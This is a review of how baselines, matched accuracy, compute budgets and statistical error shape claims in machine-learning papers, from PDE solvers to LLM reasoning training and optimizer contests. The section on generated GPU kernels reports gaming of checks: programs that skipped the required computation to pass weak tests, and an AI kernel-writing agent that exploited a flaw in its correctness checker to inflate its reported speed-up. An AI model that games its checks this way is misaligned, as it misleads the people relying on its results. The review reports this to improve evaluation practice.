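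Their study shows that the choice of how to measure computing cost can decide which method wins. On the seepage problem, the solver needed far fewer arithmetic operations than the network for the same accuracy. But the network was slightly faster on an ordinary processor, and about ten times faster again on a GPU, because GPUs handle its kind of arithmetic efficiently. Authors who make claims about time should therefore name the hardware and explain why their choice is fair to both methods. McGreivy and Hakim think that running both on the same type of processor is usually fairest. They also warn against comparing a network built for one equation with a general-purpose package, which is slower because it is designed to handle many equations.

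### Counting the cost of training

Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the cost of producing training data and training the network, which is reasonable only if people will use the network a very large number of times. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many uses it takes to recover that cost:

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{solver}} - t_{\text{network}}}$$

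Here $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the times to generate the data and train the network, and $t_{\text{solver}}$ is the time taken by a solver with the same accuracy as the network. If the network is no faster than that solver, it never breaks even. $C_{\text{train}}$ should include tuning time, since each extra trial is another training run.

*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds data and training time to the speed comparison in the original Fourier neural operator paper. The network took 0.005 seconds per run and the solver 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold difference. One application in the original paper needed 30,000 runs, which would take the solver just over 18 hours. The network needed two and a half minutes for the runs and about 12 hours for data and training, so it was about 1.5 times as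 fast as the solver for the whole job.

Even that figure comes from comparing the network with the slow, fine-grained solver. The better solver in McGreivy and Hakim's rerun would take about 0.035 seconds per run. If it were accurate enough for this application, it would finish all 30,000 runs in under 20 minutes, and the network would break even only after about 1.4 million runs. This estimate is rough because the timings come from different computers, but it shows how much the break-even point depends on comparing the methods at equal accuracy.

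Huang and colleagues also measured break-even points on the seepage problem. In one test, a network trained on 500 solutions took 9.5 milliseconds per run on a 512 × 512 grid. The solver could match the network's error on a 64 × 64 grid in 8.9 milliseconds, so the network was slightly slower and could never break even, even though it ran on a GPU and the solver on a single processor core. Comparing the two on the 512 × 512 grid, where the solver took 437 milliseconds, would give a 46-fold speed-up, but the finer grid did little to reduce the network's error, which depended mainly on the amount of training data. On the 64 × 64 grid, a network trained on 1,000 solutions did better, but still needed about 31,000 runs to break even.

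Neural networks are more promising on harder problems. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, compared eight models with solvers of matched error on the same GPU hardware. The networks often needed hundreds of thousands of runs to break even on simple equations, but typically only a few thousand on flows past several obstacles. As the problems became harder, the computation needed for the matched solver rose much faster than that needed to run the network. Zhang and colleagues consider this a more optimistic picture than McGreivy and Hakim's.

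The networks' errors also grew on the harder problems, and a low break-even point doesn't help if the answer is too inaccurate for the job. The result for obstacles also depends on the solver. When Zhang and colleagues coarsened the grid enough to save even 10% of the running time, the solver's error rose sharply, so the matched solver remained slow. If another solver lost accuracy more gradually, the networks would need more runs to break even. Zhang and colleagues also left out the computation used to pretrain the four foundation models in the test, on the grounds that many users share it.

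*DGNet* (2026) compares its network with a standard solver at several mesh sizes on an equation that models nerve signals, and reports the same accuracy as the fine-mesh solver with a fraction of the computation. This follows the equal-accuracy rule, but the comparison includes only one type of solver, so readers can't tell whether a more efficient one would do better. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) reports that the solver was faster than its network on six of ten tasks, by up to 36 times. The network was clearly faster on two, by factors of 2.6 and 3.0. Those times are not matched for accuracy, so a coarser run of the solver might reduce or remove the network's advantage on those two tasks.

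### Speed-ups for generated programs

Language models now rewrite programs to make them faster, and researchers report the old running time divided by the new one. The new program must give the same answers as the old one, so correctness takes the place of equal accuracy. Researchers also have to choose which old program to time.

Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, had language models improve kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. The best version of one kernel was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from. The search should be credited only with the 2.03-fold speedup, because its starting version was already about five times as fast as the naive draft.

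A fair starting point is not always enough, because speed-ups can vary between machines. One change in settings made a task 1.174 times as fast on one machine but only 1.0049 times as fast on another of the same model. Across a standard set of 100 kernel tasks, the language model wrote a correct program for 51%, and the median speed-up over the usual software was 1.0001, which is practically none.

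The largest apparent speed-ups came from programs that skipped the required computation. Two seemed to be 61,000 times as fast because they returned their input unchanged. They were supposed to replace negative numbers, but the test inputs were all positive, so the unchanged input was the correct answer. Chen's system sends any speed-up above tenfold to a person for review, which caught both.

Chen compares these cases with the AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing agent from Sakana AI. The agent had exploited a flaw in the code that checked its programs, and removing the results that relied on this flaw reduced its reported average speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49. Chen treats this as another example of a weak baseline, but the ratio would have been wrong even with a good baseline, because some of the new programs had not passed a valid test of correctness.

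The search method also needs a baseline. On one task, Chen compared a language model with random search, which makes random changes, and allowed each 20 attempts. Random search found an equally fast program, apparently because the task left little room for improvement. But only three of its attempts were usable, compared with 11 to 14 of the language model's. A table listing only the best program from each search would not have shown that the language model was more reliable.

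### Language model agents on equal budgets

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some systems combine several agents, which may divide the work, criticise each other or vote. The additional steps and agents require more calls to the model, and extra calls alone can improve results.

Suppose a model solves 60% of programming problems in one attempt, and an elaborate system that makes three calls solves 85%. The system seems to add 25 points. But if the plain model makes three independent attempts and a set of tests can recognise a correct program, it succeeds with probability

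$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 0.936$$

At the same number of calls, repeated attempts beat the elaborate system by almost nine points. The actual gain would be smaller because real attempts are less independent, as a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. The gain also depends on having a reliable test. Without one, a majority vote among the model's three answers raises accuracy from 60% to only about 65% if there is just one possible wrong answer.

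*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) compared elaborate agents with a simple loop on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. The loop called the model again whenever its program failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the agents and much cheaper. The paper argues that researchers should report an agent's cost together with its accuracy.

Later comparisons fix the computing budget in advance. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and several multi-agent designs the same number of tokens for reasoning. They tested models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5) on questions that required combining several facts. The single agents did as well or better, which suggests that many of the earlier gains from multi-agent designs came from extra computing.

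Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality from information theory. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is everything the first agent has read, and $M$ is the message it writes for the next agent using only $C$, then

$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the documents behind it, and it may lose some. One agent that reads everything therefore has an advantage, provided that it makes perfect use of what it reads. Real models do not, especially when the text is long or cluttered. Tran and Kiela accordingly predict that several agents become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its context, or when the budget is larger.

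In 18 comparisons on harder practical tasks compiled in *PACE* (2026), multi-agent systems solved an average of 4.2 percentage points fewer tasks than single agents given the same number of iterations. The gap was 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Each comparison used only 20 tasks, so one task changes a result by five points, and the comparisons covered two multi-agent designs. This is too little evidence to conclude that single agents are better, but there is no sign that adding agents helped.

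The choice of single-agent baseline also matters. In another set of results in *PACE*, multi-agent systems won 42% of comparisons against a single model that answered once, but only 25% when the single model could sample several answers and choose the most common one. Both figures somewhat understate how well the multi-agent systems did, because the published single-model scores were the best of several. Two designs were exceptions, beating repeated sampling by 1.3 and 2.7 points at similar computing cost. In one, copies of a model debate before answering, and in the other, a model combines several drafts.

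These tests use tasks that one agent can finish alone, so they are weak evidence about projects too large for a single agent to keep track of. A team of agents can also save time by working in parallel, even if it uses as many tokens as a single agent. Authors who claim that advantage should measure time and run the single model's repeated attempts in parallel too.

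## Measuring both methods properly and judging the margin

Even a well-chosen and carefully tuned baseline gets the wrong score if researchers measure it badly. Work on reasoning in language models shows this clearly because the baseline is usually the same model before training, so a wrong baseline score has to come from the measurement rather than from a poor choice of method or a faulty copy of it.

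The training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Common tests are MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and two American school competitions, the AMC (40 problems from 2023) and the harder AIME (30 a year).

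### Starting scores that were too low

In 2025 several papers reported large gains from odd versions of this training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a smaller model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem.

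In a 2025 blog post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including these two. They compared each paper's starting score with Qwen's official figures and with results from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which retested many models under one protocol. Prabhu also worked on that study. Most of the seven papers gave starting scores that were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model.

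The table makes this comparison for MATH-500, with all scores in per cent.

| Model and training | Reported start | Retested start | Reported score after training | Reported gain | Gain over retested start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards for answer format only | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
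| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column mixes two protocols because nobody remeasured the trained models. If a better protocol also added 15 points to the trained model's score, the reported gain would stay the same. If training had mainly taught the model to cope with a poor protocol, the gain would shrink roughly as shown. Finding out requires scoring both models again under the same protocol, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and every answer used to calculate a score.

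The gains probably shrink. Adding 15 points to 78.5 would give more than 93%, but no model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested from the same starting point scored above 83%. Oat-Zero, the best of those that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, reached 79.4%. That was 15.1 points above the retested starting point, close to the 14.2 points in the table.

The correct starting score is less clear. Qwen's report gives 55.4%, but on the full MATH test set and with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues accept that comparing scores obtained with and without worked examples is not fully fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

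### How the settings lowered the scores

Chandak and colleagues had to infer the causes from the settings each paper described. They suspected the prompt, how answers were extracted from the output, the temperature and the limit on output length. The best evidence on prompts comes from Shao and colleagues themselves, who tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts.

| Prompt | Answers the program could read (%) | Correct (%) |
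|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 78.9 | 49.4 |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Prompt from another training project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 85.4 | 63.2 |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 93.1 | 61.6 |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 84.1 | 68.8 |

The main experiments used the default prompt, which scored lowest. The placeholder text added 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Shao and colleagues note that other random texts did not always help, so the 68.8% is partly due to a lucky choice of text.

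A separate problem is that the scoring program can miss correct answers. It usually looks for the final answer inside a box command in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and marks the answer wrong if it can't find one. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems but puts only four-fifths of its correct answers in a box. It scores 56%, and training it only to use the box would add 14 points. Unreadable answers can't explain all the results in the table, though, because the "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default but more correct ones.

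When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, scores for the same model changed by up to 15 points. The papers they surveyed used temperatures from 0 to 0.7. They recommend finding the best temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across tests, which amounts to tuning the baseline.

Limits on output length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens in the same survey. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, so a low limit penalizes whichever model writes longer solutions. The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, which is a good reason to run both models on the same machine.

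### Replies from the researchers

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team accepts that differences in prompts make starting scores hard to compare between papers, but maintains that its findings hold across several prompts. In its experiments, models trained with the default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended up with similar scores. However, the untrained model scored 49.4% with the default prompt and 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, so the gain from training must have been about 14 points smaller with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt.

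The team's explanation is that training strengthens habits the model already has; it had never argued that random rewards teach a model mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, and 28.0% of the rest. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Making the original model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without further training.

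Random rewards can have this effect because the training algorithm limits how much an update can change a token's probability. In these experiments the limit was 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 hits its limit at 0.024. Likely tokens can therefore gain probability more freely than unlikely ones. When the team removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

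The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports the original gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. It recommends testing new methods on several model families and using random rewards as a control. This is good advice whichever starting score is right, because a new reward that does no better than a random one has no demonstrated value.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their single training problems may have helped mainly by correcting the format of the answers. They found that format also explained a large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems, but some single problems produced gains that format didn't explain.

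In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this directly. Their method rewards a model for being confident in its answer, without checking whether the answer is right. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward for the correct format alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the format reward, 52.8% with random rewards and 57.7% with the confidence reward. The starting score on MATH-500 was also within a point of the score Hochlehnert and colleagues found in their retest.

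About five points of this gain therefore can't be due to format. But on four of the five benchmarks, the researchers trained the models on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training questions, five of the six models gained at most 1.1 points. Most of those five already scored above 85%, so they had limited room to improve.

### When odd rewards work

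In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked when such results hold. They trained two models on maths and logic problems with different rewards. They hypothesised that random rewards work only if the model is already good at the task, which they measured by whether it could find the right answer in several attempts. The table shows accuracy in per cent. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and the Operation problems ask the model to apply newly defined rules.

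| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every row. Random rewards helped much less and made Llama worse at maths. Training on one example followed a similar pattern, with gains mainly on tasks where the model was already strong.

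Wu and colleagues used the Operation problems to argue against another explanation, that Qwen had memorized the test. Given the first 80% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 40% of the time, which suggests that many of the problems were in its training data. It never did this for the Operation problems, but random rewards still helped on them. Memorization is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it may contribute on MATH-500.

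The study has the same problem with its baseline as the papers it examines. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Training on random rewards raised the study's score to 57.5%, which is still below their baseline. A model that often fails on one attempt but succeeds within several may have an ability that training can bring out, or the settings may be spoiling some of its answers. The SynLogic results are more convincing. Qwen scored 1.5% after training with the format reward and 42.6% with correct rewards, so learning the format can hardly explain the gain.

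### A retest under one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided mixed protocols by scoring starting and trained models in the same way. They used one software package and one type of processor, gave each model suitable prompts and its best sampling settings, and set generous output limits. They ran AIME and AMC with ten random seeds and the larger benchmarks with three. The table gives some of the results in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

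| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3, reinforcement learning | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3, reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
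| LIMR, reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero, reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (start)** | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| OpenThinker, supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger one. Other teams trained it further with reinforcement learning, but when the resulting models were retested, only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the benchmarks. Open-RS3's reported score on AIME 2024 was 46.7%, but it scored 29.7% in the retest, about the same as R1-Distill-1.5B.

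Reinforcement learning did more for models without that earlier training. LIMR and Oat-Zero both made large gains on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but neither improved on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older benchmarks. They also conclude that Qwen's ordinary instruction tuning usually works better. That is true on MATH-500, but on AIME 2024 both models scored far above the instruction-tuned version. Another model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six benchmarks.

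Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, gave the most consistent gains. OpenThinker's gain carried over to AIME 2025. The comparison of training methods is uneven, however, because OpenThinker learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while LIMR and Oat-Zero had no teacher model.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

A model can also gain an unfair lead by getting more attempts at each question. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a question and *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate is

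$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no correct answer. With three correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but give the starting model only one or five attempts. They recommend giving both models the same number of attempts and plotting accuracy against that number. Averaging over *k* separate attempts (avg@k in some papers) doesn't favor the model given more attempts, because it estimates the same quantity as pass@1, only more precisely.

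Hochlehnert and colleagues' results show why the whole curve is useful. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt each, but by only 0.6 points with five attempts and 0.2 with ten. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This helps a user who wants one answer, but it doesn't show that the model can solve new problems. On AIME 2025 the lead shrank less, from 4.4 points to 2.2.

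Tu and colleagues also retested published models, averaging 32 attempts per question. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, close to the 29.7% in the other retest. Some models scored higher than their developers had reported, so the errors did not all favour the new method. Tu and colleagues compared each trained model's score with its published score, not with the score of its starting model, so this part of the study shows how much scores depend on settings but not how much the gains shrink.

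Models can differ in how many questions they try to answer. In a test of factual knowledge, an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning left only 63. On the questions both answered, the first was right 17.4% of the time and the second 17.1%. If a benchmark counts unanswered questions as wrong, the second model gets credit for every lucky guess. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on the questions both models answered.

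### How much of the margin is luck

Suppose that both models have the same settings and one attempt per question, and the trained model leads by five points. Whether this means anything depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

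for a model that answers 30% of 30 questions correctly. That is about eight points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 12 points if the models' results are independent. A margin of five points on one run each is then compatible with anything from a deficit of about 19 points to a lead of about 29. On a 30-question exam, five points is only one or two questions.

Some of this error comes from random sampling in each run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each, and scores for a single model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Averages became much more stable with ten runs, so they recommend at least ten on small benchmarks. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three runs, which seems too few for a 30-question exam like AIME 2024.

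The rest of the error comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and more runs can't reduce it. With *K* runs on the same questions,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

where the first variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and the second measures how much its result on one question varies between runs. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, the total standard error of one run is about 8.3 points. The retest put the part due to runs at 4.8 points, which leaves about 6.7 for the choice of questions.

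| Test | Answers generated | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one run | 30 | 8.3 |
| 30 questions, ten runs | 300 | 6.9 |
| 30 questions, unlimited runs | | 6.7 |
| 300 questions, one run | 300 | 2.6 |

Ten runs on 30 questions take about as much compute as one run on 300 similar questions, but leave more than twice the error in the measured score. Extra runs are still worthwhile when no more questions exist, as with a yearly exam.

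STILL-3, for example, averaged six points more than its starting model on AIME 2024, over ten runs each. The standard error due to seeds is about 2.3 points, so STILL-3 probably is better on those 30 questions. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, its lead was only 1.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that it had not significantly improved, which is a reasonable judgment about maths problems in general.

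Researchers can also reduce the error without adding questions by comparing the two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In this invented example, two models answer the same 500 questions.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 280 | 20 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 40 | 160 |

The baseline scores 60% and the new model 64%. If researchers treat the two scores as independent, the four-point margin has a standard error of 3.1 points and could easily be luck. But the models differ on only 60 questions, and the new model wins 40 of them. The standard error of the paired difference is

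$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{40 + 20 - (40-20)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. The margin is now 2.6 standard errors, and two equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. With several runs, researchers should average each model's results on each question before taking the differences. They need the individual answers for this, and most papers print only the totals, which is another reason to publish every answer.

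### How these results have aged

Most of the models tested here were small open ones from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have overtaken them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that reinforcement learning added little covers only small models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

The calculations apply to any model, and high scores don't make a small test more informative. At 95% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is still about four points, and a better model can gain at most five points.

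## What reviewers, venues and shared benchmarks can do

Authors who strengthen their baselines reduce the improvement they can report, so good advice alone may not change what they do. Other people can check authors' choices or make some of those choices for them. Conferences give reviewers written rules, and contest organisers fix the baseline and the tuning budget before anyone enters. Researchers have also begun to publish large collections of tuned baselines and to use language models to write new ones.

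### Conference rules

At the main machine learning conferences, reviewers may ask for a missing baseline, but organisers discourage vague requests. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the leading language processing conferences, tells reviewers to name the missing baselines rather than just say that recent ones are missing. Its list of common problems in papers includes baselines with too little tuning of their settings or prompts. Reviewers should treat a request for an extra experiment as a suggestion unless the paper's claim depends on it. They should apply the same test before asking for a comparison with a closed model, because outsiders know little about these models and the test questions may have been in the training data.

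NeurIPS (2026) asks area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviewers, to tell authors which problems could decide the outcome, such as an incorrect proof or a missing critical baseline. Authors can report new results in their reply, but they cannot submit a revised paper at that stage, and reviewers still base their recommendation on the original. ICML tells reviewers who notice missing prior work to consider whether including it would change the paper's conclusions. By that test, leaving out a method that scores above the new one is a much more serious fault than leaving out one that scores far below it.

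Conferences also have to decide when a rival method is too recent to require as a baseline. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets the limit at two months before the paper deadline. ICLR uses the same period for its 2026 conference but counts only peer-reviewed publications.

| Venue | Work that is too recent to require | Must authors compare with older preprints? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Yes |
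| ICML 2026 | Public for less than two months | Yes |
| ICLR 2026 | Published for less than two months | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | Published for less than three months | Usually not |

These differences matter because many methods first appear as preprints. Suppose a team posts a strong method online in January 2025 and never publishes it in a journal or conference. A reviewer for ICML 2026 could treat it as a missing baseline. A reviewer for ICLR 2026 could mention it, but could not recommend rejection because it was missing. Under ICLR's rule, authors don't have to search through thousands of unreviewed papers, but they also don't have to compare with a method that everyone in their field may already use. A cut-off date can excuse authors for omitting a stronger method, but their own method still isn't the state of the art.

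Other rules protect papers that do not set a record. ICLR tells reviewers that falling short of the state of the art is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. ACL Rolling Review treats this as a weakness only if the authors claimed state-of-the-art results, and it warns reviewers against dismissing a method as too simple. ICML asks for separate ratings of soundness and significance, so a careful paper with a small gain can still get full marks for soundness. If reviewers followed these rules, authors would risk less by tuning their baselines well.

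*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as a claim about how predictable children's lives are. One item is a justification of the baselines, and the guidance adds that authors should describe how they trained and optimised them. Another item covers hyperparameter tuning. Kapoor and colleagues did not design the checklist for papers that introduce new methods, though they think parts of it could help there.

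Written rules take little effort to introduce, but there is little evidence that they improve baselines. The most encouraging figures are for code sharing. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included the code and data needed to repeat the results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them, and the share rose to more than 75%. Reviewers can see whether code is shared more easily than whether baselines were carefully tuned. In research on SMOTE, the choice of baselines did not improve even as significance tests became common.

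### A contest with a fixed baseline

Optimizers show why some researchers want more than rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* cites a list of well over a hundred, most of which hardly anyone uses. The main evidence for each comes from the paper that introduced it. Later comparisons by other researchers are rarely conclusive, because supporters of a losing method can always find fault with the set-up. The paper's proposed solution is AlgoPerf, a contest run by a working group of MLCommons, an organisation that develops machine learning benchmarks.

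Entrants submit only a training algorithm. The organisers provide the networks, data, timing code and hardware, and every entry runs on the same type of machine, with eight graphics processors. The eight main tasks include speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. Each task has a target score, which entrants try to reach as quickly as possible within a time limit. The organisers also built baselines from eight popular optimizers, using tens of thousands of tuning trials. Few researchers proposing a new method could run that many trials to tune a rival one.

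Entrants can choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supply one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it (the 2023 design allowed 20), train with each, and count only the fastest. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must have no settings for the user to choose. It gets one run per seed and three times the time limit, and any tuning it does counts towards its time.

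The final score rewards algorithms that are reasonably fast on most tasks. It is the area under a curve that shows the share of tasks on which an entry is within a given factor of the fastest. With a maximum factor of four, the calculation reduces to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{w} \max\left(0,\; \frac{4 - r_w}{3}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $r_w$ is the entry's time on task $w$ divided by the fastest entry's time. Suppose there are four tasks. An entry is fastest on the first, takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest on the second and 2.5 times as long on the third, and misses the target on the fourth. It earns 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, for a score of 0.58.

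Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first results.

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the leaderboard | 10 | 5 |
| Entries that beat the baseline | 5 | 1 |
| Winner | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
| Winner's score | 0.778 | 0.854 |
| Baseline's score | 0.571 | 0.819 |
| Winner's average speed-up over the baseline | 28% | 8% |

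Only six of the 15 entries beat their baseline. Under self-tuning, the four losing entries all scored below 0.34. In the SMOTE review, 68 of 69 papers ranked their own method first. The comparison is loose because the two groups come from different fields and people may enter a contest with ideas they would not publish. But it fits the view that authors' methods win so often partly because authors control the baselines.

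The self-tuning winner was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, although the baseline had five settings to try and the winner had none. Distributed Shampoo was 24% faster than the self-tuning winner on the tasks that both completed. Neither winner was best on every task. Distributed Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry in either category reached the target on every task.

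Because the scores are relative, they depend partly on the other entries. The external baseline lost its points on the molecular task because another entry was more than four times as fast on a variant of that task. By the formula, this lowered its score by only about 0.02. The organisers had added such variants to discourage entries that fit the main tasks too closely, but removing them hardly changes the rankings.

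The contest also can't show that an optimizer is good in general. It tests specific programs, and its tasks included no text-generating language model. For example, the Schedule-Free method behind the self-tuning winner came last on text in the diffusion-model tests.

Contests of this kind take a lot of computing time. Each externally tuned entry needed 350 training runs, with five settings and five seeds for each of 14 tasks, including the variants. An entry's runs took 3,469 hours in total on average, or about 145 days on one machine. The whole contest took about 49,240 hours. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest reducing this by dropping the variants, shortening the time limits and using three seeds instead of five.

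The organisers also had to make two software frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, run equally fast. Without modern features, the gap could reach 60%, and one speech network originally ran twice as fast in PyTorch. The final differences were mostly within 12%, which is still more than the self-tuning winner's 8% lead. When two entries use different frameworks, a lead that small could come from the software.

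### Speedruns

In a speedrun, each record becomes the next baseline. The best-known example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight graphics processors, and everyone can read and copy the fastest program. The first version took 45 minutes, and by 2025 the record was under three minutes.

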